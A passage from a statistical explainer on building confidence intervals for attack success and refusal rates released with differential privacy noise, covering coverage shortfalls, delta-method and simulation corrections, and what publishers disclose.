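| Underlying rate | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78 | 312 | 7,800 |
| 10% | 217 | 867 | 21,700 |
| 5% | 411 | 1,640 | 41,100 |
| 1% | 1,970 | 7,880 | 197,000 |

The rule requires about 25 times as many records for a rate of 1% as for a rate of 50%. When successes are rare, 1 − p is close to 1 and Np(1 − p) is close to the expected number of successes, so the rule requires about 20 successes at ε = 1, 80 at ε = 0.5 and 2,000 at ε = 0.1. For a refusal rate near 100%, these thresholds apply instead to the number of requests the model answered. The rule covers only the privacy noise, and the textbook interval has other problems when successes are few.

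Kao and Reiter note that researchers recommend an ε of about 1 or less, while practitioners often choose larger values to get more accurate results. At ε = 5 the threshold is 0.78 expected successes, so a publisher using that value can ignore the noise in almost any single rate. The columns for ε = 0.5 and 0.1 matter to a publisher that wants strong protection or has to divide one privacy budget among many releases.

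### Miao and Li's simulation

The best-known measurement of the shortfall comes from Miao and Li's work at Meta on a similar problem, estimating calibration ratios. A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it predicts match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on 80% of the days for which the model forecast an 80% chance of rain. The calibration ratio is the average predicted probability divided by the share of cases in which the event happened, so a ratio of 1 is ideal.

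The simulated logs had 5,000 or 10,000 records, each with a predicted probability and a yes-or-no outcome, and the true ratio was 1.1. Records counted equally in half of the settings and had random weights between 1/3 and 3 in the other half, as in a survey that counts some respondents more heavily than others. The privacy noise was Gaussian, with ε = 0.2, 0.5, 1 or 4 and δ at one in a million. Each setting had 1,000 simulated datasets. For each dataset, 95% intervals were built with and without a correction and checked for whether they contained 1.1.

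Without privacy noise, the intervals for 5,000 unweighted records covered the true ratio 95.1% of the time and had an average width of 0.061. With noise but no correction, the width stayed at 0.060 or 0.061 for every ε, but coverage fell to 23.1% at ε = 0.2. Both corrections tested brought coverage back to about 95%.

The coverage formula can be checked against these results. Dividing the published width of the formula-corrected interval by that of the uncorrected one gives R, which the coverage formula uses to predict the uncorrected interval's coverage. At ε = 0.2, for example, R is 0.367/0.060 ≈ 6.1, and the predicted coverage is 25%.

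| ε | 5,000 unweighted: simulated | 5,000 unweighted: predicted | 5,000 weighted: simulated | 5,000 weighted: predicted | 10,000 unweighted: simulated | 10,000 unweighted: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23.1% | 25% | 7.6% | 9% | 35.4% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 56% | 20.5% | 22% | 69.9% | 68% |
| 1 | 78.2% | 80% | 39.8% | 42% | 87.0% | 87% |
| 4 | 93.5% | 94% | 86.7% | 87% | 94.5% | 94% |

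The predictions are all within about 2 points of the simulated figures. Each simulated figure comes from 1,000 runs and has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so chance can explain much of the difference.

Miao and Li repeated the exercise with Laplace noise. As in the running example, the Laplace shape made coverage higher than the formula predicts. For 5,000 weighted records at ε = 0.2, the intervals covered the true ratio 41.6% of the time, compared with a predicted rate of about 34%.

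The 23.1%, and the 7.6% in the worst weighted case, are not typical of a safety rate. Miao and Li released five noisy sums for each unweighted dataset, so each sum received only a fifth of the privacy budget, and they used the textbook rule for Gaussian noise, which adds more noise than necessary. At ε = 1, the noise on each sum had a standard deviation of about 28, against 1.4 for the single count in the running example. Weighting increased the noise further, because it required a sixth sum and let one record change a sum by as much as 3. Switching to Laplace noise, with no other change, raised the unweighted coverage at ε = 1 from 78.2% to 93.6%.

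If only the share of positive outcomes among the 5,000 records (about 45%) had mattered, one Laplace count would have been enough. R at ε = 0.2 would then be 1.02, and the uncorrected interval would cover the true share more than 94% of the time. A publisher can therefore avoid most of the shortfall by releasing fewer numbers.

### Synthetic logs

Some data holders publish a synthetic dataset instead of a noisy count. They fit a statistical model to noisy summaries of the real records and draw synthetic records from it. An analyst who applies the textbook formula to the synthetic records also ignores the privacy noise, but the mistake is harder to notice.

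*Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families* (Asiaee and Pal, 2026) reports the coverage of an interval that ignores the noise, for the mean of 1,000 normally distributed observations. Coverage was 14.6% at ε = 0.1, 67.9% at ε = 1 and 83.1% at ε = 10, where the privacy noise is tiny. Coverage is still low at ε = 10 because drawing 1,000 synthetic records adds a second sampling error as large as the first. R is therefore √2 even without privacy noise, and the coverage formula gives 2Φ(1.96/√2) − 1, or 83%.

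Adding more synthetic records lowers coverage further, because the textbook formula treats them as real data. In another of Asiaee and Pal's experiments, coverage fell from 68.5% when the synthetic dataset was as large as the real one to 13.6% when it was 50 times as large. Someone who receives a synthetic attack log therefore needs to know how many real attempts it is based on and how much noise went into the model.

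### Why the shortfall fades in large logs

The noise on a count has a standard deviation of √2/ε whether the log holds 400 records or 4 million, because one person can change the count by at most 1. Dividing the count by N gives the rate, so the noise in the rate has a standard deviation of √2/(εN), which shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The sampling error of the count grows with √N, so the sampling error of the rate shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N.

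If the log in the running example grows from 400 to 40,000 attempts at ε = 0.1, the sampling standard deviation of the rate falls tenfold, from 1.5 points to 0.15, and the standard deviation of the noise falls a hundredfold, from 3.5 points to 0.035. R drops from 2.56 to 1.03, its value for the original log at ε = 1. For a given rate, R depends only on ε²N, so a tenfold cut in ε raises R as much as a hundredfold cut in the number of records. The two standard deviations are equal, and R is √2, at about 22 records for ε = 1 and 2,200 for ε = 0.1.

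In Asiaee and Pal's simulations with Gaussian data, squared error fell steeply with sample size while the privacy noise dominated, and more gently once sampling error was larger. Among the sample sizes they tried, the privacy variance first fell to the sampling variance or below at 500 for ε = 2, 5,000 for ε = 1 and 10,000 for ε = 0.5. These sizes are larger than those for a single Laplace count because using Gaussian noise and allowing a wider range of values both increase the privacy variance. In a separate check on 20 combinations of ε and sample size, the sum of the two variances matched the observed variance to within 3.7%.

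A larger sample makes the privacy noise matter less only if the noise is added once, to the total. In the coin-flip survey of the first section, each respondent randomizes their own answer, so the number of random errors grows with the number of respondents. With a true rate of 10% and answers that are truthful 75% of the time, the interval has to be about 3.1 times as wide as one that ignores the coin flips, whether the survey has 400 respondents or 4 million. The running example, at nearly the same ε, has an R of 1.03. *Adaptive Confidence Sets for Nonparametric Density Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) covers a harder problem of this kind, estimating the shape of a whole distribution from individually randomized data. It also found that intervals have to account for the privacy noise to keep their coverage.

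Not every statistic benefits from a larger sample in this way. *On the Statistical Complexity of Estimation and Testing under Privacy Constraints* (2022) contrasts a yes-or-no rate with the unknown endpoints of a uniform distribution. Sampling error can dominate for the rate, but the privacy requirement always makes estimates of the endpoints worse. The error of the largest value in a sample already shrinks like 1/N, so the privacy error never becomes small by comparison.

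### A limit on every private method

Laplace noise adds an error proportional to 1/(Nε). Asiaee and Pal state a lower bound implying that, for yes-or-no data and ε up to 1, no private method can improve on that order at every underlying rate. Whatever private method the publisher uses, there is some rate at which the mean squared error is at least c/(N²ε²), where c is a fixed positive constant, so the typical error at that rate is at least of order 1/(Nε).

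Two logs of 400 attempts, one with 40 successes and one with 50, can be made identical by changing ten records. At ε = 0.1, each change can alter the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.1, so all ten can alter it by a factor of at most e. Telling the two logs apart is therefore as hard as detecting one person's record at ε = 1, where the tester of the first section is wrong at least 27% of the time. A method that reliably estimated the rate to within 1 percentage point could distinguish 10% from 12.5%, so no private method can be that accurate at this ε and log size. In general, two logs that differ in 1/ε records, and hence by 1/(Nε) in their rates, are hard to tell apart.

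This argument compares two particular logs, while the theorem concerns the underlying rates from which logs are randomly drawn. Asiaee and Pal connect the two by citing *The Cost of Privacy* (Cai, Wang and Zhang, 2019), but the current version of that paper states the relevant theorem for many averages estimated together. *Privacy and Statistical Risk* (Barber and Duchi, 2014) gives a more direct proof for a single rate. It shows that if two underlying rates differ by h, the probability of any published result differs by at most 2Nαh, where α is the most that one record can change such a probability. For small ε and δ = 0, α is at most about ε/2. Two rates that differ by 1/(2Nε) therefore give results whose probabilities differ by at most one half, so any test between them is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. The argument also works for δ above zero if δ is small compared with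 ε, as it is in practice.

The bound leaves room to improve the constant. For example, the discrete Laplace distribution has a slightly smaller variance than the continuous one. But at N = 400 and ε = 0.1, where 1/(Nε) is 2.5 percentage points, redesigning the noise cannot reduce the privacy error to a small fraction of a point, so a reduction that large requires more attempts or a larger ε.

Barber and Duchi also point out that, for bounded data, ε can shrink as fast as 1/√N without harming the rate of convergence (how fast the error falls as N grows). But this is a poor guide to choosing ε. If ε = 1/√N and the attack success rate is 10%, R is 4.8 at every N, so the interval is almost five times as wide as it would be without noise, even though the error falls at the usual speed. To keep the widening below 5% at that attack success rate, ε has to be at least 14.7/√N.

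## Correcting the interval by formula

A reader who knows how the publisher generated the noise can correct the interval with simple arithmetic. If the total is public, the variance formula from the previous section is enough. If the total is private, the rate is a ratio of two noisy counts, and the reader needs the delta method to approximate its variance. In that case, the amount of noise in the rate depends heavily on which two counts the publisher released.

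### When the total is public

Write S for the number of successes, N for the number of attempts and r = S/N for the rate. If the publisher adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to S alone, the corrected interval is

r ± 1.96·√(r(1 − r)/N + 2/(ε²N²)),

where the reader uses the noisy rate for r. Suppose that ε = 0.1 in the running example and the draw is +17, so the evaluator publishes 57 successes, a rate of 14.3%. The uncorrected interval runs from 10.8% to 17.7% and misses the underlying rate of 10%. The corrected one runs from 6.5% to 22.0%.

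Using the noisy rate for r introduces a small bias. Lin, Bun and colleagues (2023) show how to remove it in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling*. The square of a noisy rate is too large on average by the noise variance v, so r(1 − r) is too small by the same amount. They add v back and divide by N − 1, which makes the sampling term (r(1 − r) + v)/(N − 1). In the running example at ε = 0.1, this changes the half-width by only about 0.01 points. In a log of 20 attempts at the same ε, v would be 0.5, which is more than r(1 − r) can ever be, so without the adjustment the estimated sampling variance would be negative on average.

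The two terms under the square root are separate, so you can change the first without changing the second. If the log is a random sample of 400 of last week's 1,000 attempts and the target is last week's rate, the factor of 0.6 from the second section applies only to the sampling term.

### The delta method

A smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. If an estimate is a curved function of a noisy number and the noise is small, an analyst can therefore replace the curve with its tangent at the number's true value. The error in the estimate is then the tangent's slope times the error in the number, and the estimate's variance is the slope squared times the number's variance.

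A ratio a/b has two inputs and so two slopes. Let A and B be the true values and r = A/B. Raising a by 1 raises the ratio by 1/B. Raising b by 1 lowers it by about A/B², which is r/B. Adding the two effects gives

error in the ratio ≈ [(error in a) − r·(error in b)]/B.

In the first section, noise of +1.7 on the successes and −0.9 on the failures raised the total by 0.8. The approximation gives an error in the rate of (1.7 − 0.1 × 0.8)/400, or 0.405 percentage points, compared with an actual error of 0.404.

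The variance follows from the usual rule for a difference of two quantities:

variance of the ratio ≈ [Var(a) − 2r·Cov(a, b) + r²·Var(b)]/B².

Cov(a, b), the covariance, measures how much the two errors move together. The formula subtracts it because a ratio hardly changes when its numerator and denominator rise together. The interval is the noisy ratio plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance the formula gives.

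Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, recommend the delta method for Microsoft's online experiments, where analysts report the percentage change in a metric between two groups of users. Fieller's interval, an older alternative, also treats the numerator and denominator as bell-shaped but doesn't approximate the ratio with a straight line. Its formula is longer, and it approaches the delta-method interval as g = (1.96 × standard deviation of b / B)² shrinks. In simulations without privacy noise, with 20 yes-or-no observations in each group, the delta method covered the true change 94.0% of the time and Fieller's interval 95.4%. With 200 or more per group, both were within 0.3 percentage points of 95%. In the running example, g is at most 0.02 even at ε = 0.1, so the simpler delta-method formula gives nearly the same interval as Fieller's.

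### Miao and Li's correction, step by step

Miao and Li apply the delta method to the calibration ratio from the previous section. The publisher releases noisy versions of all the sums that the calculation uses, and the analyst works only with those.

1. Compute the means, variances and covariance of the two averages from the noisy sums, as if the sums were exact.
2. Convert these from averages to sums by multiplying the means by the noisy number of records, and the variances and covariance by its square.
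3. Add the known noise variance to the variance of the numerator, and likewise for the denominator. Leave the covariance alone.
4. Put the results into the formula for the variance of a ratio.

The entire correction happens in the third step. When the noise is independent of the data, the variance of a noisy sum is the variance of the original sum plus the variance of the noise. If the publisher drew the noise for the two sums independently, their covariance does not change. Asiaee and Pal prove that the variances add in the same way for a broad class of statistical models with Gaussian noise, again because the noise is independent of the data.

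A success rate needs fewer sums than a calibration ratio. Each outcome is 0 or 1, so the counts alone determine the sampling variances and the covariance. But every success is also an attempt, so the numerator is part of the denominator. The simplest way to handle the overlap is to write the rate in terms of two counts that do not overlap, the successes S and the failures F:

r = S/(S + F).

An extra success raises the rate by (1 − r)/N, and an extra failure lowers it by r/N. The delta method then gives

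variance ≈ [(1 − r)²·Var(S) + r²·Var(F) − 2r(1 − r)·Cov(S, F)]/N².

Among N attempts, both counts have sampling variance Nr(1 − r). Their covariance is −Nr(1 − r), because one more success means one fewer failure. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to each count adds 2/ε² to each variance, and the expression simplifies to

r(1 − r)/N + 2((1 − r)² + r²)/(ε²N²).

The first term is the ordinary sampling variance. It stays the same even if the number of attempts is random, as in a traffic log, because the rate has this variance for any given number of attempts.

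The published counts of 41.7 and 359.1 give a noisy total of 400.8 and a rate of 10.4%. Multiplying the two variance terms by the squared total gives 37.4 for sampling and 1.6 for noise, which sum to 39.0. Dividing the square root of that sum, 6.24, by 400.8 gives a standard error of 1.56 percentage points. The 95% interval is 7.4% to 13.5%.

### Which two counts to release

Many publishers would more naturally release the successes and the attempts, since those are the numerator and denominator of the rate. This is an expensive choice. Under add-or-remove privacy it raises the sensitivity from 1 to 2, as the first section explained, so the Laplace noise on each count has variance 8/ε². The two draws are independent, so Miao and Li's third step applies directly, and the noise contributes

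8(1 + r²)/(ε²N²)

to the variance of the rate. For successes and failures the contribution is 2((1 − r)² + r²)/(ε²N²). At a rate of 10%, the numerators are 8.08 and 1.64, so releasing successes and failures leaves about a fifth as much noise variance for the same ε.

*Mean estimation in the add-remove model of differential privacy* (Kulesza, Suresh and Wang, 2023) explains the difference geometrically. Adding one record can move the pair (successes, attempts) by (1, 1) or (0, 1). Noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 2 also masks moves that no record can cause, such as two more successes with no more attempts, and this extra masking reduces accuracy. If the pair is (successes, failures) instead, one record can move it by (1, 0) or (0, 1), which are exactly the largest moves that noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1 has to mask.

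They also analyse a design between the two, which centres the outcomes. Each success counts as +½ and each failure as −½, so one record changes the sum by only half a unit. The publisher releases this sum and the number of attempts. The noise variance is exactly twice that from releasing successes and failures, at every rate. In their experiments with 10,000 simulated values, releasing the two complementary sums instead of the centred sum and the total roughly halved the squared error.

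A publisher who has to release successes and attempts can still reduce the noise by splitting the budget unevenly. At a low rate, an error in the number of attempts matters much less than an error in the number of successes. At a rate of 10%, the best split gives 82% of ε to the successes and 18% to the attempts, which lowers the numerator from 8.08 to 3.59. That is still more than twice 1.64, and the publisher would have to guess the rate in advance to choose the split.

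The table gives the standard error of the rate for each design in the running example. Without noise it is 1.50 points.

| Counts released | Noise variance × ε²N² | Standard error at ε = 1 | Standard error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and attempts, equal budgets | 8.08 | 1.66 points | 7.3 points |
| Successes and attempts, best division | 3.59 | 1.57 points | 5.0 points |
| Centred sum and attempts | 3.28 | 1.57 points | 4.8 points |
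| Successes and failures | 1.64 | 1.53 points | 3.5 points |

At ε = 1 the choice of design matters little, because sampling error dominates. At ε = 0.1 the worst design gives an interval twice as wide as the best. The publisher would have to raise the privacy budget ε from 0.1 to about 0.22 to make up for this.

Releasing successes and failures gains less with Gaussian noise, because the calibration depends on the straight-line length of the largest move, which is √2 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0). At a rate of 10%, this release leaves about two-fifths of the noise variance, instead of a fifth. Lin and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to the successes and the sample size. In their design, hiding the sample size multiplies the noise variance by 2(1 + r²) compared with publishing it.

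Most of the extra error from hiding the total is avoidable. Kulesza and colleagues prove that, for large logs, hiding the total need not increase the worst-case error. At a rate of 10%, the successes-and-failures design even has less noise variance than the public-total formula (1.64 versus 2). But the two designs offer different privacy guarantees. As the first section explained, ε = 1 under add-or-remove privacy guarantees only ε = 2 when someone replaces a record.

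The newest refinement is the two-stage method in *Instance-Optimal Moment Estimation in the Add-Remove Model of Differential Privacy* (Takakura, 2026). The publisher uses a small part of the privacy budget to estimate the rate r and the total roughly, centres the outcomes on the rough rate instead of on ½, and uses the rest of the budget to release the centred sum. One record can then change that sum by at most about r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. In a large log, the noise variance approaches the variance of the noise on a single count multiplied by the square of that larger value. At a rate of 50%, this is half the noise variance from using noisy counts of successes and failures, which could help with a refusal rate in the middle of the range. At 10%, the two methods' variances are 0.81 and 0.82 times that of a single count, so using even 1% of the budget on the first stage would cancel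 the gain.

Takakura also proves that, for values anywhere between 0 and 1, no ε-differentially private method can do better than this limit near a given large dataset. More elaborate designs can therefore barely improve on noisy successes and failures when attack success rates are around 10% or less.

*Differentially private ratio statistics* (Shoham and Ligett, 2025) shows why adding noise to the finished rate works badly for ratios in general. The noise must be large enough for the most sensitive log that could exist, however large the actual log is. When the total is private, adding one success to a log that holds a single failure moves the rate from 0% to 50%. Noise calibrated to that change has a standard deviation of 71 percentage points at ε = 1. Adding noise to the counts instead avoids this problem, because one record changes a count by at most 1 in any log.

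### A total that shares noise with the successes

In the successes-and-failures design, readers add the two noisy counts to get the total, so the noise on the successes is in both the numerator and the denominator of the rate. A reader who treats the noise in the total as independent will leave out the resulting covariance.

The total's noise has variance 4/ε², and its covariance with the noise on the successes is 2/ε². Leaving out the covariance gives a noise variance of (2 + 4r²)/(ε²N²). At a rate of 10%, the numerator is 2.04 instead of 1.64, which makes the interval slightly too wide. At a refusal rate of 90%, the numerator is 5.24 instead of 1.64, and the standard error for 400 requests at ε = 0.1 is 5.9 percentage points instead of 3.5.

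Miao and Li's instruction to leave the covariance unchanged is therefore correct only for counts with independent noise. A reader can follow it safely by using the formula in S and F, which uses only the counts to which the publisher added noise. The same applies to totals summed over many cells. If a publisher releases noisy counts for five types of attack, their sum contains five noise draws, and each cell's count shares one of those draws with the sum.

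### Intervals on the log scale

The intervals so far extend equally far on both sides of the published rate, but sampling error is not symmetric when successes are few. A count varies more when the underlying rate is higher, so a rate well above the published one fits the data better than one equally far below. Miao and Li note that analysts often handle such skewed ratios by building an interval for the logarithm and converting its ends back.

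By the delta method, the standard error of log r is the standard error of r divided by r. If SE is the corrected standard error, the interval runs from

r·e^(−1.96·SE/r) to r·e^(1.96·SE/r).

For the published counts of 41.7 and 359.1 at ε = 1, the log scale gives an interval of 7.8% to 14.0%, compared with 7.4% to 13.5% on the ordinary scale. The lower end of the log-scale interval cannot be negative. When the total N is public, the variance of log r is 1/S − 1/N + V/S², where V is the variance of the noise on the successes. This is one of the two terms in the variance that Shoham and Ligett use for the ratio of two rates.

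The log scale suits sampling error better than it suits privacy noise, which is symmetric and has the same spread at every rate. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the draws are +17 and −9, so the published counts are 57 and 351. The ordinary interval is 7.2% to 20.8%, and the log interval is 8.6% to 22.7%. At this ε, privacy noise makes up about four-fifths of the variance in the running example, so the error has too little skew to justify the log interval's longer upper side. The log interval also cannot be computed in about 1.1% of releases, because the noisy number of successes is zero or negative and has no logarithm.

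For a refusal rate near 100%, taking the logarithm of the rate does not help, because the skew is at the other end. The log odds, log(S/F), work at both ends. Their variance is

1/S + 1/F + (2/ε²)(1/S² + 1/F²)

when both counts have Laplace noise of scale 1/ε. The reader builds the interval for the log odds and converts each end back to a rate by dividing the odds by one plus the odds. In the main example at ε = 1, the interval is 7.7% to 13.9%. If a model refused 396 harmful requests and answered 4, with the noisy counts happening to equal the true ones, the ordinary interval at ε = 1 is 97.8% to 100.2%. On the log-odds scale it is 96.7% to 99.7%. The second interval at least contains only possible rates, though with 4 answered requests neither calculation is reliable.

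Asiaee and Pal's theorem also works on this scale, because the log odds are the natural parameter of their model for yes-or-no data. They compare an estimate that treats the noisy statistic as exact with one that models the noise. The difference between the two becomes negligible relative to their errors as the log grows and the noise shrinks. A reader who divides one noisy count by the total therefore loses little accuracy, as long as the interval accounts for the noise.

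### When the formula holds

The straight-line approximation requires a denominator that stays well away from zero. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits, points out that a ratio of two normally distributed quantities has neither a finite mean nor a finite variance, because the denominator is occasionally close to zero. The delta method therefore gives the variance the ratio would have if those rare cases never happened. Lin and colleagues rule them out by replacing any noisy sample size below 2 with 2. They also cite a rule that the normal approximation is reasonable if the denominator's standard deviation is less than a tenth of its mean.

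When the released counts are successes and failures, the noise on their total has a standard deviation of 2/ε, so the test requires more than 20/ε attempts, which means more than 20 at ε = 1 and more than 200 at ε = 0.1. The running example passes at both values of ε. At ε = 0.1, its noisy total would fall below half its true value less than once in 80 million releases.

Approximating the ratio by a straight line also misplaces its centre slightly. With Laplace noise on the success and failure counts, the mean of the noisy rate differs from the log's rate by about (4r − 2)/(ε²N²). In the running example at ε = 0.1, the difference is −0.1 points, against a standard error of 3.5 points. Deng and colleagues recommend correcting for this kind of bias, which matters mainly in small samples.

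The total error also has to be roughly bell-shaped for the multiplier of 1.96 to be right. This requires enough successes and failures. Shoham and Ligett suggest counts of at least 30 for their two-group ratio. The noise also must not dominate. Lin and colleagues prove 95% coverage under the assumption that the noise variance grows more slowly than the sample size, which for Laplace noise means that ε²N becomes large. If Laplace noise were the only source of error, 1.96 standard errors would cover 93.7%, so its shape lowers coverage only slightly as long as the other conditions hold. Miao and Li's tests with Laplace noise found coverage close to 95%.

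None of these formulas accounts for people who contribute several attempts. The term r(1 − r)/N assumes independent outcomes, and the noise terms assume that one privacy unit changes one count by at most 1.

### What the publisher has to disclose

To apply the correction, a reader needs to know ε, which counts the publisher released, and which noise distribution it used. In the running example at ε = 0.1, the standard error is 3.5 or 7.3 points depending on the counts released. The reader needs the name of the distribution even when the publisher states both ε and δ, because Laplace and Gaussian noise differ so much in variance.

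The reader needs to know the distribution and scale of the noise on each count, and which counts received their own noise draw and which the publisher calculated from others. The privacy unit and the definition of neighbouring logs define what the guarantee protects and let the reader check the noise scale. If the publisher capped the number of attempts per person, the reader also needs the cap, because dropping records can change the rate itself.

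Disclosing all this is safe only if the publisher fixed the procedure without looking at the data. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) states this as an assumption and gives an extreme example of violating it. The procedure "publish 40, whatever the log contains" satisfies the definition of differential privacy because its output is the same for every log. But if the evaluator chose 40 by looking at the log, anyone who reads the description learns the true count. A more realistic mistake is to set the noise scale at 5% of the number of successes, in which case a disclosed scale of 2 reveals that there were 40.

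Publishers also need to disclose any adjustments they make after adding noise. They sometimes replace negative counts with zero, or change noisy counts to add up to a known total. *Transparent Privacy is Principled Privacy* warns that forcing released data to match required totals makes them harder to use for statistics. Suppose a publisher decides that the total of 400 can be public after all, and subtracts 0.4 from each of the noisy counts 41.7 and 359.1 so that they sum to 400. The noise left in the successes is half the difference between two draws. Its variance is 1 instead of 2, so a reader who relies on the stated scale will make the interval too wide. Replacing negative counts with zero has a less predictable effect, because the noise no longer has a mean of zero. Publishers can solve both problems by releasing the unadjusted noisy counts next to the adjusted ones, which does not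 weaken the privacy guarantee if the adjustment used only noisy or public numbers.

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for NIST, describes the factors practitioners should consider in differentially private software and the common hazards of putting the mathematics into practice. For a single safety rate, the evaluator needs to disclose only a few details. In the running example, the evaluator could write: "We added independent Laplace noise of scale 1 to each count, which gave 41.7 successes and 359.1 failures. The privacy unit is one record, added or removed (ε = 1). Each person contributed one attempt. We did no rounding or clipping."

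## Correcting the interval by simulation

A reader can also estimate the effect of the privacy noise by adding more of it. If fresh noise from the same distribution typically moves the published rate by a third of a percentage point, the original noise probably moved it by about as much. The simulation takes a few lines of code and no calculus, and for a single rate it gives nearly the same interval as the formula. But when the noisy total can come close to zero, the simulation fails more badly than the formula.

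### Adding the noise again

Miao and Li propose this Monte Carlo method as an alternative to their formula. For a rate based on noisy counts of successes and failures, it works as follows.

1. Divide the noisy successes by the noisy total to get the rate r.
2. Draw fresh noise for each count from the publisher's distribution, add it to the published counts and recompute the rate. Do this about 200 times.
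3. Take the difference between each recomputed rate and r, square it, and average the squares. The average estimates the variance that the privacy noise contributes.
4. Add this average to the textbook variance, r(1 − r)/N. The 95% interval is r plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the sum.

In the running example, the published counts of 41.7 and 359.1 give a rate of 10.40%. Here are four possible redraws at ε = 1.

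| Fresh noise on successes | Fresh noise on failures | Recomputed rate | Difference (points) | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −1.1 | 10.54% | +0.14 | 0.020 |
| −2.1 | +0.3 | 9.92% | −0.48 | 0.230 |
| +0.2 | +1.4 | 10.41% | +0.01 | 0.000 |
| +1.3 | −0.4 | 10.70% | +0.30 | 0.090 |

The squares average 0.085, compared with 0.101 from the delta-method formula. The textbook variance is much larger, at 2.33, so adding it to each estimate gives nearly the same standard error, 1.55 points from only four redraws and 1.56 from the formula.

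At ε = 0.1, where the noise makes up about four-fifths of the variance, the number of redraws matters more. The width of the interval varies by about 6% from one run to the next with 200 redraws, but only by about 1% with 10,000, and the extra computing time is negligible.

Fresh noise has to be added to the same counts that originally received it. In this example those are the successes and the failures, and each redrawn total is their sum. The simulation then automatically accounts for the noise that the numerator and denominator share, whereas a reader using the formula has to include it explicitly.

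### Noise on top of noise

The redraws use only published counts and a published noise distribution, so they count as post-processing. A reader can make a million of them without using any privacy budget.

Miao and Li acknowledge that the same restriction makes the estimate slightly biased. The publisher added noise to the true counts, but the reader can only add it to counts that are already noisy. If the total is public, this does not affect the simulated noise variance, because the same noise moves a count of 57 as much as a count of 40. If the total is private, the simulated variance depends on the noisy total. At ε = 0.1, the noise on a total of 400 has a standard deviation of 20, or 5%, which makes the simulated variance too large or too small by about 10% in a typical release. These errors nearly cancel over many releases. The formula has the same weakness because it also divides by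 the noisy total.

*An Approximate Monte Carlo Simulation Method for Estimating Uncertainty* (Ashmead, Hawes and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approximation to a much larger problem. The algorithm that protected the 2020 US Census adds noise to a long series of counts, then adjusts the results so that no count is negative and all the tables agree. No formula describes the error that remains. Ashmead and colleagues rerun the whole algorithm on its own output, as if that output were the confidential file.

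To check this, Ashmead and colleagues ran the algorithm 100 times on the confidential 2010 file and 100 times on a single protected version of it. The two sets of runs generally gave similar estimates of the error, and the resulting intervals were valid. They expect the approximation to get worse as the noise increases, because the protected version then resembles the original less. Their interval is for the count in the confidential file, so it leaves out sampling error, as does the interval for a log's own rate.

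### Coverage and width after correction

Miao and Li tested both corrections on the simulated calibration ratios described earlier, where ignoring the noise had cut coverage to as little as 7.6%. The table shows the results for 5,000 records with Gaussian noise. Without privacy noise, the average interval width was 0.061 for unweighted records and 0.078 for weighted ones.

| Records | ε | Width by simulation | Coverage by simulation | Width by formula | Coverage by formula |
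|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.2 | 0.370 | 94.5% | 0.367 | 94.3% |
| Unweighted | 0.5 | 0.156 | 95.2% | 0.156 | 94.6% |
| Unweighted | 1 | 0.094 | 94.8% | 0.094 | 95.0% |
| Unweighted | 4 | 0.064 | 94.3% | 0.064 | 94.2% |
| Weighted | 0.2 | 8.783 | 94.9% | 1.532 | 93.9% |
| Weighted | 0.5 | 0.549 | 94.6% | 0.535 | 94.0% |
| Weighted | 1 | 0.274 | 94.1% | 0.272 | 94.0% |
| Weighted | 4 | 0.101 | 95.1% | 0.101 | 94.9% |

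With 10,000 records, coverage was between 94.6% and 95.8% for both methods. With Laplace noise, it stayed between 93.6% and 95.9% in every setting. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

The corrected intervals are wide because privacy noise makes the data less informative. A perfectly calibrated model has a ratio of 1. When the true ratio is 1.1, the unweighted interval at ε = 1 still usually excludes 1, although it is about 50% wider than it would be without the noise. At ε = 0.2, it is six times as wide and usually includes 1, so the analyst can no longer tell that the model is miscalibrated.

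### When the denominator comes near zero

The weighted intervals at ε = 0.2 have good coverage but are too wide to be useful. Their average width is 8.78 by simulation and 1.53 by formula, for a true ratio of 1.1. Miao and Li also give each method an interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width, so lower is better. The formula scored 1.9. The simulation scored 9.0, only slightly better than the 10.3 for the interval that ignores the noise.

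A few enormous intervals cause the high average. In this setting, the Gaussian noise on each of the six sums has a standard deviation of about 506, and the denominator is only about 2,270. A redraw adds more noise to the already noisy sums, which raises the standard deviation to about 716 and leaves the denominator only 3.2 standard deviations from zero.

About one redraw in 2,800 therefore has a denominator within 50 of zero. The numerator is about 2,500, so the recomputed ratio is typically 50 or more in absolute value instead of 1.1. One such value among 200 redraws adds about 12 to the simulated variance and makes the interval more than 13 units wide. This happens about 70 times across 1,000 datasets with 200 redraws each.

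More redraws don't help, because the variance being estimated is infinite, as the previous section noted for ratios of normal variables. The chance that a noisy denominator falls within a small distance h of zero is proportional to h, while the squared ratio at that distance is proportional to 1/h². Each halving of h therefore doubles the contribution to the average squared ratio, which grows without limit. Laplace noise has the same problem, because it also gives the noisy denominator a positive density at zero.

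The ratio can still look almost normal. According to earlier work cited in *The Quotient of Normal Random Variables* (2018), its shape depends largely on the denominator's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. When this is small, draws near zero are very unlikely to appear in practice. *Ratios* describes how to justify the calculation by cutting off the denominator's distribution before it reaches zero and using the "pseudo" mean and variance of what is left. The formula correction also leaves out the draws near zero, and it uses the noisy denominator without adding noise a second time, which is why its intervals grew less. At the true values of the sums, the formula would give a width of about 1.3.

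On the log scale, the average widths were more reasonable, at 1.34 by simulation and 1.27 by formula, but coverage was 91.5% by simulation and 97.5% by formula. Redraws with a negative or zero sum may explain the gap, because they have no log ratio. With these settings, about 7% of the datasets would have at least one such redraw among 200. If the code counted the intervals for those datasets as misses, that would account for most of the gap.

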